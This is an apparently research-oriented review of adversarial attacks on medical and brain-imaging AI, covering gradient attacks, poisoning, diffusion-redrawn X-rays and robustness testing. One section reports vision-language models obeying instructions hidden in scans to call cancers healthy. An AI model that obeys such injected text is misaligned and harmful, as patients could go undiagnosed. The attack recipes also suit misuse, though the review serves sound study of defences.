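# Adversarial examples in medical and brain-imaging AI, and the case for mandatory robustness testing

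## Adversarial examples and where medical models meet them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the textbook case, the input is a photograph, and the model puts the original and the altered version in different classes even though a person sees no difference between them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, the layered models behind most current image recognition, and one group coined the term.

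Hospitals now run the same kind of model on medical images. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, showed that the attacks also work on classifiers for eye, chest and skin images. In brain research, small changes to a dataset can also make a model look better than it is. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) covers both these changes and ones that ruin a model's predictions. The risk from either kind of manipulation depends first on the route the data takes and who can access it along the way.

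### From the scanner to the report

By December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 531 AI algorithms for radiology, as Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues note in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024). Their paper describes a single tool that screens abdominal CT scans for fatty liver in the University of Pennsylvania's health system.

The scanner sends its images to the hospital's central image store, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Each file uses DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores the pixel values with a header describing the patient, the scanner and the settings. Once a technologist marks the scan as complete, the PACS forwards the relevant images over a private connection to a cloud server. Software on the server checks that the scan is of the right type, outlines the liver and the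 spleen, and averages the density inside each outline in Hounsfield units, the CT scale of density. A liver average below 40 units counts as a sign of fatty liver. The server sends the measurements to the reporting software and pictures of the outlines to the PACS, where a radiologist can check the outlines before the measurements enter the report. Over 60 days the system processed 991 scans, at an average of 2.8 minutes each.

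Someone could change the data at nearly every step of this route, starting before a digital image exists. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes a specially computed patch to a camera lens, so that every photograph is altered as it is taken. After capture, the weak points are those of hospital IT in general. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, distinguish data in transit, at rest and in use. DICOM images travel over ordinary internet protocols, which offer little protection. The standard has included an encrypted connection since 2000, but some systems do not support it. Images at rest are also vulnerable, since studies between 2015 and 2020 each found hundreds of PACS installations exposed to the internet, and the numbers grew over time. Data in use has to be unencrypted in the server's memory.

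An attacker who finds an exposed archive still needs much more to carry out a successful adversarial attack. An intruder who controls the last link, between the server and the reporting software, doesn't need an adversarial example because they could rewrite the number directly. The technique is worth the effort for someone who can alter the image but not the result, or who has to get past a human check.

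At Penn, people check a picture of the outlines. This would reveal a liver outline that ran into the kidney, but not whether the pixel values inside a correct outline are the ones the scanner recorded. Other models run before any radiologist looks at the scan. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, describes tools that move urgent scans up the reading list. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, recommends using image-reading AI to route scans to the right diagnostic tool, because DICOM headers may be incomplete. A wrong output from a sorting model could delay or misdirect a scan even if the diagnostic model worked perfectly.

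Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image when they capture it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Storing hashes is a simple form of provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and what people have done to it. It does not help against the patch on the lens, because the patch alters the image before the device computes the hash.

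### From the volunteer to the shared dataset

Research data goes through more steps, and more people handle it. Much brain-imaging research uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. *Effective workflow from multimodal MRI data to model-based prediction* describes a typical process in which researchers acquire the scans, preprocess them, divide the brain into regions and compute a connectome before they begin machine learning. A functional connectome is a table of correlations that show how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. A map with 268 regions gives 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 pairs, each with a value between −1 and 1.

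Many groups then work from shared collections such as the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study and the UK Biobank. Tejavibulya, Rolison and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health*, recommend large open datasets of this kind as a practical way to reduce bias. The data are legitimately edited throughout this process. Before release, a laboratory often has to remove identifying details, and the DICOM header alone has more than 4,500 possible fields, according to Eichelberg and colleagues. Preprocessing then changes the image values. A hash made at the scanner therefore matches nothing in the table of correlations that an outside researcher eventually downloads, and a dishonest edit would be one among many legitimate ones.

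The person who prepares a dataset can also do more than most hospital attackers, because that person can alter every participant's data and knows the diagnosis or test score that the model is supposed to predict. Researchers usually guard against misleading results by training the model on some participants and testing it on the others. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* explains that this split loses its value if information about the test participants accidentally slips into training, a fault called data leakage. An enhancement attack does comparable damage deliberately. Someone subtly alters the whole dataset so that models trained and tested on it appear more accurate than they are, even when the participants are split correctly. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* demonstrates this with several kinds of brain-connectivity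 model.

These models are meant to yield a predictive biomarker, a term with a loose and a strict meaning. The FDA's *BEST Resource* (2016) defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process or a response to an intervention, and features of a scan can qualify. In the loose sense, a biomarker is predictive if it helps to predict a diagnosis, a trait or a response to treatment. A connectome model that predicts a participant's sex already meets that standard.

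The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Predictive Biomarker* (2016) sets a stricter standard. It reserves the term for a biomarker that identifies people who are more likely than similar people without the biomarker to be helped or harmed by a treatment or an exposure. One of its examples is HLA-B\*5701, a gene variant that marks HIV patients at risk of severe skin reactions to the drug abacavir. Establishing such a link usually takes a randomised trial that includes people with and without the biomarker, because those who have it might do better on any treatment, or on none. By this definition, a connectome score that only separates depressed patients from healthy volunteers is not a predictive biomarker, even if it is highly accurate and withstands tampering.

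### What an attack consists of

A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies the attack. The *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack or test may make to any pixel or feature. Finlayson and colleagues set ε at 0.02 when they altered chest X-rays. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that would be about five of the 255 steps of grey in an 8-bit image.

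A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. NIST classifies attacks by similar criteria and adds the stage at which the attack happens. Finlayson and colleagues give one specific hypothetical example in which a dermatologist wants to bill for unnecessary operations, an insurer requires a model to confirm that surgery is needed, and the dermatologist can edit the skin photographs before submitting them.

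A *white-box attack* uses full knowledge of the model. Finlayson and colleagues attacked their melanoma classifier this way, computing the image changes directly on it. A *black-box attack* works without access to the model's internals. For this, the team trained a second network of the same design, computed the changes on that network and then fed the altered skin images to the original. This approach often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. Under NIST's definitions, though, it is a gray-box attack, an intermediate category, because the attacker knows the model's design and lacks only its parameters. Stricter black-box methods submit queries to the model and use its outputs to find the changes. NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box attacks assume more knowledge than most real attackers would have, and NIST describes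 them as mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

The attacks described so far are all *evasion attacks*, which change the input to a trained model. In *data poisoning*, someone changes the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, if a few training X-rays of diseased lungs carry a faint mark and the label "healthy", the model may classify any later X-ray with that mark as healthy. An enhancement attack changes both the training and test data so that the model seems to succeed.

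A *natural corruption* is a disturbance that nobody chose, such as scanner noise, file compression or a patient's movement during an MRI scan. Tejavibulya and colleagues list differences between scanners as a routine source of problems in brain imaging. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) warn in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that a model trained on one hospital's data may perform poorly on another's. NIST excludes such failures from its taxonomy because they involve no adversary.

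### How to compute the change

Training a neural network relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The training software works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles reversed, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input to push the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

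$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input (a list of pixel values or connectome entries), $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one number for each pixel, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then moves each pixel by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

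The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

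Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the length of each step. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, so $x+S$ is the set of all inputs within the budget of the original. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps on each medical image.

Testers use the same formulas to attack every test case, then report the *robust accuracy*, the share of cases the model still gets right under that attack and budget. PGD is popular for this because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also acknowledged that there might be rare, worse points that PGD misses, so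 passing this hard test does not prove that a model is safe.

### Chosen noise and random noise

A linear model shows why such small changes can have such large effects. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the features change by $\eta$, the score changes by $w^\top \eta$, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. Goodfellow and colleagues note that when every feature moves by ε in the worst direction, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of features. The shift therefore grows with $n$ even when ε stays the same.

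Take a connectome with 35,778 features and a model in which every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Each correlation moves by 0.02, far too little to stand out in a table of values between −1 and 1. If every move goes in the worst direction, the shift is

$$0.02 \times 0.001 \times 35{,}778 \approx 0.72.$$

Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each move. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of features:

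$$0.02 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{35{,}778} \approx 0.004.$$

The chosen change is about 189 times more effective than the random one, although both alter every feature by the same amount. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which converts its score into a probability, and a participant's score of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of having the disorder. The chosen change lowers this to about 40% and flips the diagnosis, while the random change typically moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Random noise would have to move each correlation by nearly 3.8 to have the same effect, which is impossible because correlations range from −1 to 1.

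*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the same square-root relationship holds for linear classifiers in general. The random noise needed to cause an error exceeds the adversarial noise by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The paper also covers cases between random and adversarial noise. If an attacker can change the input only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions, the change needed is only ten times as large as when the attacker can use all of them.

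Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this reasoning explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its FGSM version fall in different linear pieces of the network's function, which bends more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Whatever causes the gap between chosen and random noise, a model's tolerance of random noise is no evidence that it tolerates chosen noise. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network that classified handwritten digits got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training, which means training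 on adversarial examples themselves, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

The inference also fails in the other direction, as the connectome example shows. Real disturbances rarely change the 35,778 correlations independently, since a fault in one region's signal affects all 267 of that region's correlations at once. If a new scanner raised every correlation by 0.02, the effects would cancel in a model with equal numbers of positive and negative weights, and the score wouldn't change. In a model with only positive weights, they would add up to a shift of 0.72. The worst attack could shift either model's score by 0.72, because the worst-case shift depends only on the size of the weights and not on their signs. The two models would therefore appear equally fragile in an adversarial test that measured this shift, and only a test with data from the new scanner would show the difference.

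## Diagnostic models misled by small changes to scans, signals and text

In April 2018 the FDA permitted a program for diabetic eye disease, the first image-reading AI that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. Finlayson and colleagues cited that decision when they argued that medicine had to take adversarial examples seriously. They then built three diagnostic classifiers and attacked them all. Later studies of X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides cite this experiment, and several fill gaps it left.

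### Three classifiers and two kinds of attack

The first classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic damage serious enough to need a specialist, the second checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up images of the skin for melanoma. All three used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. The team started from a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continued the training on public medical images.

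For the near-invisible attack, the team ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02 on each test image to push the model towards the wrong answer. They also made adversarial patches, which are small, plainly visible pictures that an attacker computes once over the whole training set and can then paste onto any image to force a chosen answer.

The table gives two measures for each attack. Accuracy is the share of images the model labels correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the model scores every healthy image higher than every diseased one.

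| Test images | Retina: accuracy / AUC | Chest X-ray: accuracy / AUC | Skin: accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% / 0.910 | 94.9% / 0.937 | 87.6% / 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% / 0.002 | 15.1% / 0.014 | 37.9% / 0.071 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% / 0.000 | 9.7% / 0.004 | 1.37% / 0.000 |
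| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% / 0.828 | 92.1% / 0.539 | 67.5% / 0.482 |

Under the white-box PGD attack, the models got every image wrong with an average confidence of 100%. A hospital therefore couldn't catch these errors by sending low-confidence cases to a human reader.

The last row is a control for the possibility that a patch causes errors just by hiding the disease. The team replaced the adversarial patches with same-sized pieces of ordinary medical images, taken from the images that the model had scored most strongly for the wrong answer. The models still labelled 67.5% to 92.1% of the images correctly, even though these natural patches contained real evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Most of the damage from the adversarial patches must therefore come from the computed pattern. On chest X-rays and skin images, however, the natural patches lowered the AUC to about 0.5, which means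 the models ranked patients about as well as chance even where most labels stayed right.

The PGD attack had no control of this kind. The team also judged for themselves that the changes were invisible, without testing any clinicians.

### Why some attacks carry over to another model

In the black-box test, which used changes computed on a second ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs but only to 37.9% on skin images. Finlayson and colleagues do not explain the difference.

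Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. The same attack almost completely reversed the ranking of patients in all three tasks, with AUCs of 0.002, 0.014 and 0.071. A model with an AUC near zero can still get some labels right if its scores for diseased and healthy images fall on the same side of the cut-off.

The rest may have to do with how similar the two models were. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph nodes. Their attacker cannot see or query the target model, so it has to compute the changes on a substitute, called a surrogate. They varied whether each model had been pretrained on ImageNet, whether the two models had the same architecture, and whether they had been trained on the same images.

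They also ran a control that the earlier PGD test lacked. They randomly shuffled the values of each adversarial change among the pixels, which kept the size of the change but destroyed its pattern. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, while the original changes lowered it from 0.86 to about 0.5 on retinal photographs, from 0.75 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.56 on slides.

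Pre-training on ImageNet made a large difference to the attack. When both retinal models were pre-trained, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. When both started from random weights, it cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. The effect was smaller on X-rays, where the AUC under attack was 0.31 for the pre-trained pair and 0.48 for the random pair. On lymph-node slides the effect was reversed, with an AUC of 0.61 for the pre-trained pair and 0.41 for the random pair. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred better where pre-training helped the models more, and it helped the retinal models most and the slide models not at all. They suggest this is because two networks that both start from ImageNet, and keep much of what they learned there, stay similar to each other.

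This fits the first two results in the table, where the attack transferred better on retinal photographs than on X-rays. Finlayson and colleagues' models were all pretrained on ImageNet. It is only a possible explanation, because Bortsova and colleagues did not test skin images.

The attack was weaker when the surrogate differed from the target. Against a retinal model pretrained on ImageNet, an attack using a surrogate with the same architecture but trained from random weights left the AUC at 0.80. When the architectures matched, training the two models on different images also weakened the attack substantially, even though both sets of images were halves of one collection. Earlier medical studies, including Finlayson and colleagues', had trained both models on the same data, so their black-box results describe an attacker with an unusually good surrogate.

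Bortsova and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on standard networks and public data, and should keep design details secret. Finlayson and colleagues expected developers to disclose those details instead, because journals and regulators want to know how a medical model works. Secrecy would also help less against an attacker who can query the model and learn from its answers. Bortsova and colleagues excluded such attackers from their experiments.

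### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, adds small square steps to this line that no heart produces. Two clinicians, one a heart rhythm specialist, identified 95% of the tracings altered this way when shown them beside the originals.

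The team solved this by smoothing the change before adding it to the tracing. They replaced each point of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours, using windows of 5 to 19 time points, and used PGD to optimise the unsmoothed values, so the attack could produce only smooth changes. Clinicians then identified the altered tracing 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

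The white-box attack targeted a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 public competition to classify single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records. The network sorted recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy. The attack made it misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. The attack aimed to make the network classify atrial fibrillation as normal, an error that could leave a patient untreated and at risk of a stroke.

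Han and colleagues also asked the clinicians whether each altered tracing still belonged in the same class as its original. They said yes for an average of 246.5 of 250 pairs. This check matters because if a change made a normal tracing truly show atrial fibrillation, the model's new answer would be correct. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which cardiologists gave 36 altered tracings the same labels as the 12 originals.

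Another experiment tested whether adversarial tracings still fool the network after slight interference. The team made 1,000 versions of one adversarial tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, altered tracings remained adversarial after the same treatment in 87.6% of cases. The harmful changes therefore fill a band around the original signal, and slight noise in transmission would usually not correct the model's error.

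Later research on ECG models has turned to defence, for example in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

### Tissue slides and the choice of network

All the networks described so far are convolutional. They slide small filters across an image and combine edges and textures into larger shapes. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into square patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) asked whether vision transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks.

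They trained both kinds of network to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen. On unaltered slides the two were equally good. Under white-box PGD attacks they were not:

| Perturbation budget | Convolutional network (ResNet), AUC | Vision transformer, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| ε = 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
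| ε = 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| ε = 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

The transformer also did better on a second task, with stomach cancers, where the strongest of these attacks reduced the convolutional network's score from 0.782 to 0.000. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that any large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on transformers, because they offer "inherent protection".

The paper's own data give a reason to doubt that the transformer is more robust. In a separate test on 450 image tiles, PGD at ε = 0.0015 succeeded on 50% of tiles against the convolutional network and 14% against the transformer. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 64% and 61%, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. The paper gives this result little weight on the grounds that people can begin to see a change of 0.1. But when a doctor looked at tiles with increasing amounts of noise, the estimated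 threshold for noticing it was 0.19 for attacks on the convolutional network and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer. By that measure, an attack at 0.1 could still go unnoticed. The thresholds are rough, because the doctor saw only three tiles at each strength.

Four years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked seven transformers with larger changes. All seven were foundation models, large networks that developers train once on huge numbers of slides and then reuse for many tasks. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier uses these to predict the diagnosis or tissue type. The attack searches for a single noise pattern that makes an altered image's features as different as possible from the original's. The search needs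 no diagnoses, and the attacker can add the resulting pattern to any slide.

Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on a model called UNI2-h, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It cut that model's accuracy on nine tissue types from 97.37% to 12.27%, barely better than guessing. The same pattern, unchanged, cut the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. It also worked on convolutional networks, reducing KimiaNet's accuracy on images of lung and colon tissue from 92.75% to 46.89%. Random noise with the same limit on each pixel had a negligible effect on all seven transformers.

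These results revise the conclusions of both earlier studies. Attacks transferred less well between Bortsova's models when their training data differed, but the pattern still transferred between the foundation models, even though each was trained on a different collection. The advice to rely on transformers seems to hold only for very small changes. Wang and colleagues allowed a change of 20 steps on a 255-step colour scale, or about 8% of the range. If the 2022 study also measured ε as a share of the range, this is about 50 times its strongest small attack and slightly below the 0.1 at which its transformer failed.

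Making the pattern universal can also make it easier to see. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they report "clear visual perturbations" in a set of tumour images from another source.

The attack was also much weaker in a task closer to clinical practice. SlideChat, an AI assistant that answers questions about a whole slide, combines the features of many small patches. A pattern that the team computed on SlideChat's own image encoder reduced the assistant's accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps to decide treatment, from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all tasks, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues treat this as compelling evidence that the attack affects clinical predictions. It does, but the overall loss of five points is much smaller than the collapse on single patches.

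### X-rays redrawn by an image generator

The attacks above add a pattern to the pixels and limit its size. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) instead redrew the whole X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

The attack compresses a real X-ray into the generator's internal code, adds some noise and has the generator reconstruct the picture. The prompt asks for a chest X-ray with a certain pathology, but an invented word with no fixed meaning replaces the name of the disease. The attacker adjusts how the text encoder represents this prompt until the reconstructed X-ray fools the diagnostic model, without changing the generator or the diagnostic model. Because every change passes through the generator, the changes tend to look more like normal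 variation between X-rays than like added noise.

Pal and colleagues tested three classifiers on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) alone, and then on 15 labels. For atelectasis, the AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.389 for a DenseNet, from 0.756 to 0.565 for a ResNet and from 0.678 to 0.403 for an EfficientNet. With 15 labels, all three AUCs ended between 0.44 and 0.49. The classifiers made both false-negative and false-positive errors. They labeled one X-ray showing fluid around the lung as emphysema, and several normal X-rays as diseased.

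The paper presents this attack as stronger than the usual ones, including FGSM and PGD, but the comparison is doubtful. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC on atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had used 20 steps of PGD to reduce a ResNet-50's AUC on chest X-rays to 0.000. The pixel attacks that Pal and colleagues used for comparison were probably far from full strength.

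A clinician's reading of the redrawn X-rays stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task but for only 73.8% in the task with many labels. In the other 26%, the generator may have drawn a different disease. A model that changed its answer would then be correct, so those images may not be true adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues call the clinical assessment an initial one and want several radiologists to repeat it. They have not yet tested whether the images fool models other than the one under attack.

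The study shows a limit of standard robustness tests. A redrawn X-ray can exceed the tests' perturbation budget in many places and still look right to a doctor, so a model could pass the tests and fail on such images.

### Instructions hidden in an image

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in words. They can also read text inside an image, so an attacker may be able to mislead them just by writing an instruction on the scan, without using gradients or noise. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model follows an instruction that someone has added to the material it processes, as if the instruction came from the user.

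Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on four commercial vision language models. They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers that were easy to see, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides, and asked each model to describe them. In the attacks, they added an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy. They placed it in the text of the request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before. Some versions used tiny or low-contrast lettering that a person would easily overlook.

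| Model | Cancers missed without an injected instruction | Cancers missed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core as effectively as clearly visible text, but it was much less effective against the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the cancers when the text was easy to read and 14% when it was faint, possibly because it could not read the words.

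The team then tried to protect the models by telling them to behave ethically and by having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer for signs of tampering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited. With the ethical instruction, the share of attacks that succeeded against it fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

All four models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Even without an attack, they missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers, which would have ruled them out as diagnostic tools. The type of weakness still matters for newer models. Injected text has no perturbation budget, so a model that withstands PGD perfectly could still follow the injected instructions, and a hospital would need to test for this separately. Research on the problem continues, for instance in Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language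 models for surgical decision support*.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) poisoned images of skin lesions with Nightshade, a tool that changes pictures slightly so that models trained on them learn the wrong associations. A ResNet-50 trained on the poisoned images had lower precision and recall, meaning it raised more false alarms and missed more true cases.

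This is weak evidence. Nightshade's designers built it to disrupt image generators, not diagnostic classifiers. The paper's experiment is on poisoning, but it also makes claims about defences against evasion attacks, such as a 58% reduction in their success, without describing how those attacks were run. It supports the general point that poisoned images can harm a skin classifier, but gives no reliable estimate of how many it would take.

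Medical language models face the same problem with text. Their developers collect far more of it than anyone can read, much of it from sources that outsiders can edit or add to. A false statement about a drug could enter the training data this way, and the model could later repeat it as advice. Checking scans or prompts for tampering would not help, because the input has not been altered.

### Whether ordinary artefacts do the same damage

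Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) argue in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* that routine imperfections, like small adversarial changes, might break diagnostic models every day. With Nigerian clinics in mind, they audited a DenseNet-121 model that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Under a one-step white-box attack at ε = 0.021, its accuracy on 150 test images fell from 89.3% to 62.0%.

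Gabriel and Yusuf point out that 0.021 is 2.1% of the brightness range. They write that differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission change pixels by comparable amounts. They infer that clinical systems in routine use "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone".

The inference fails because it considers only the size of the change, and random noise does far less damage than chosen noise of the same size. In a linear model with equal-sized weights and images of 224 × 224 pixels, as in the audit, random noise would have about 1/224 of the effect. The gap is also large in experiments on deep networks. Bortsova and colleagues used ε = 0.04 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, which is 2% of the range and almost exactly the budget in the audit. On chest X-rays, a one-step attack of that size lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.51. The same changes, shuffled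 among the pixels, lowered it only to 0.74.

Gabriel and Yusuf's audit did not add random noise to the X-rays, compress them or simulate a different scanner, so it does not measure how a change of scanner would affect the model. The ε of 0.021 is the smallest of the 14 attack strengths they tried, not a threshold at which the model starts to fail. The audit also underestimates what a capable attacker could do, because its attack took a single step. A 20-step attack by Finlayson and colleagues, at almost the same ε, left a chest X-ray model with no correct answers.

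None of this proves that the model is safe from routine artefacts, which often change many pixels together. A badly calibrated scanner may brighten a whole region, and compression leaves blocky patterns. When Gabriel and Yusuf slightly blurred the attacked images in the audit to try to remove the adversarial pattern, accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, about what guessing would give. They think the blur destroyed fine textures that the network relied on. If so, a slightly blurred X-ray from a patient who moved could mislead the model without any attack. But they blurred only attacked images, so the cause remains unclear. When Pal and colleagues smoothed attacked X-rays, by contrast, the AUC rose slightly. The audited model was also trained on just 600 images, which may have made it unusually fragile.

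To find out how often a given model fails under ordinary changes in image quality, researchers could blur, compress and re-expose the original test images by realistic amounts and count the errors.

In the other half of the audit, Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 patient descriptions in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English with Yoruba influences, and asked two language models for a diagnosis. Llama 3.1, a general model, got 16 of 20 right in standard English and 13 in Pidgin. N-ATLAS, a model made for Nigerian languages, went from 17 to 11. The wording was meant to resemble how patients speak and was not optimised to confuse the models. Twenty invented cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they give direct evidence of failure under ordinary conditions, which the X-ray experiment cannot provide.

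### Research models and products on the market

In most of these experiments, researchers train a network on a public dataset, or download a trained one, and attack it on their own computers. Finlayson and colleagues and Bortsova and colleagues used the same collections of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The main exceptions are the 2022 pathology study, which tested its models on patients from hospitals in Aachen and Bern, and the work of Clusmann and colleagues, who attacked commercial models through the access that any customer has. Those commercial models were general-purpose assistants, not medical devices.

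Two of the pathology papers discuss marketed products without testing them. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues name Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, which predict the course of breast and bowel cancer from slides. They presume from public information that both use convolutional networks, the type they found easier to attack. Wang and colleagues write that even proprietary systems, potentially including FDA-regulated ones, can be compromised without access to the model. Their evidence is that a pattern transferred between models that anyone can download.

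Whether the pattern would transfer to a product depends on how the manufacturer built the product. Judging by the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, a network that a company trained itself on private images would be harder to attack for someone who can't query it. If the company instead put a small classifier on top of a public foundation model, the attacker would already have most of what they need, because the pattern damages the features before they reach the private classifier.

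## Scans with findings added or erased

Most of the attacks described so far leave the medical content of an image unchanged. A forger can instead change that content by inserting a tumour into a scan of a healthy lung or replacing a real tumour with normal tissue. If a classifier labels a scan with an inserted tumour as cancerous, the label is correct for the image but wrong for the patient, and the classifier has no input other than the scan.

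A perturbation test cannot catch this problem, because it only works when the correct diagnosis stays the same. Inserting a tumour changes the correct reading of the image, and a model that kept its old answer would probably miss real tumours as well. A more accurate model doesn't help, because it should find the inserted tumour more reliably.

### Lung cancers in CT scans

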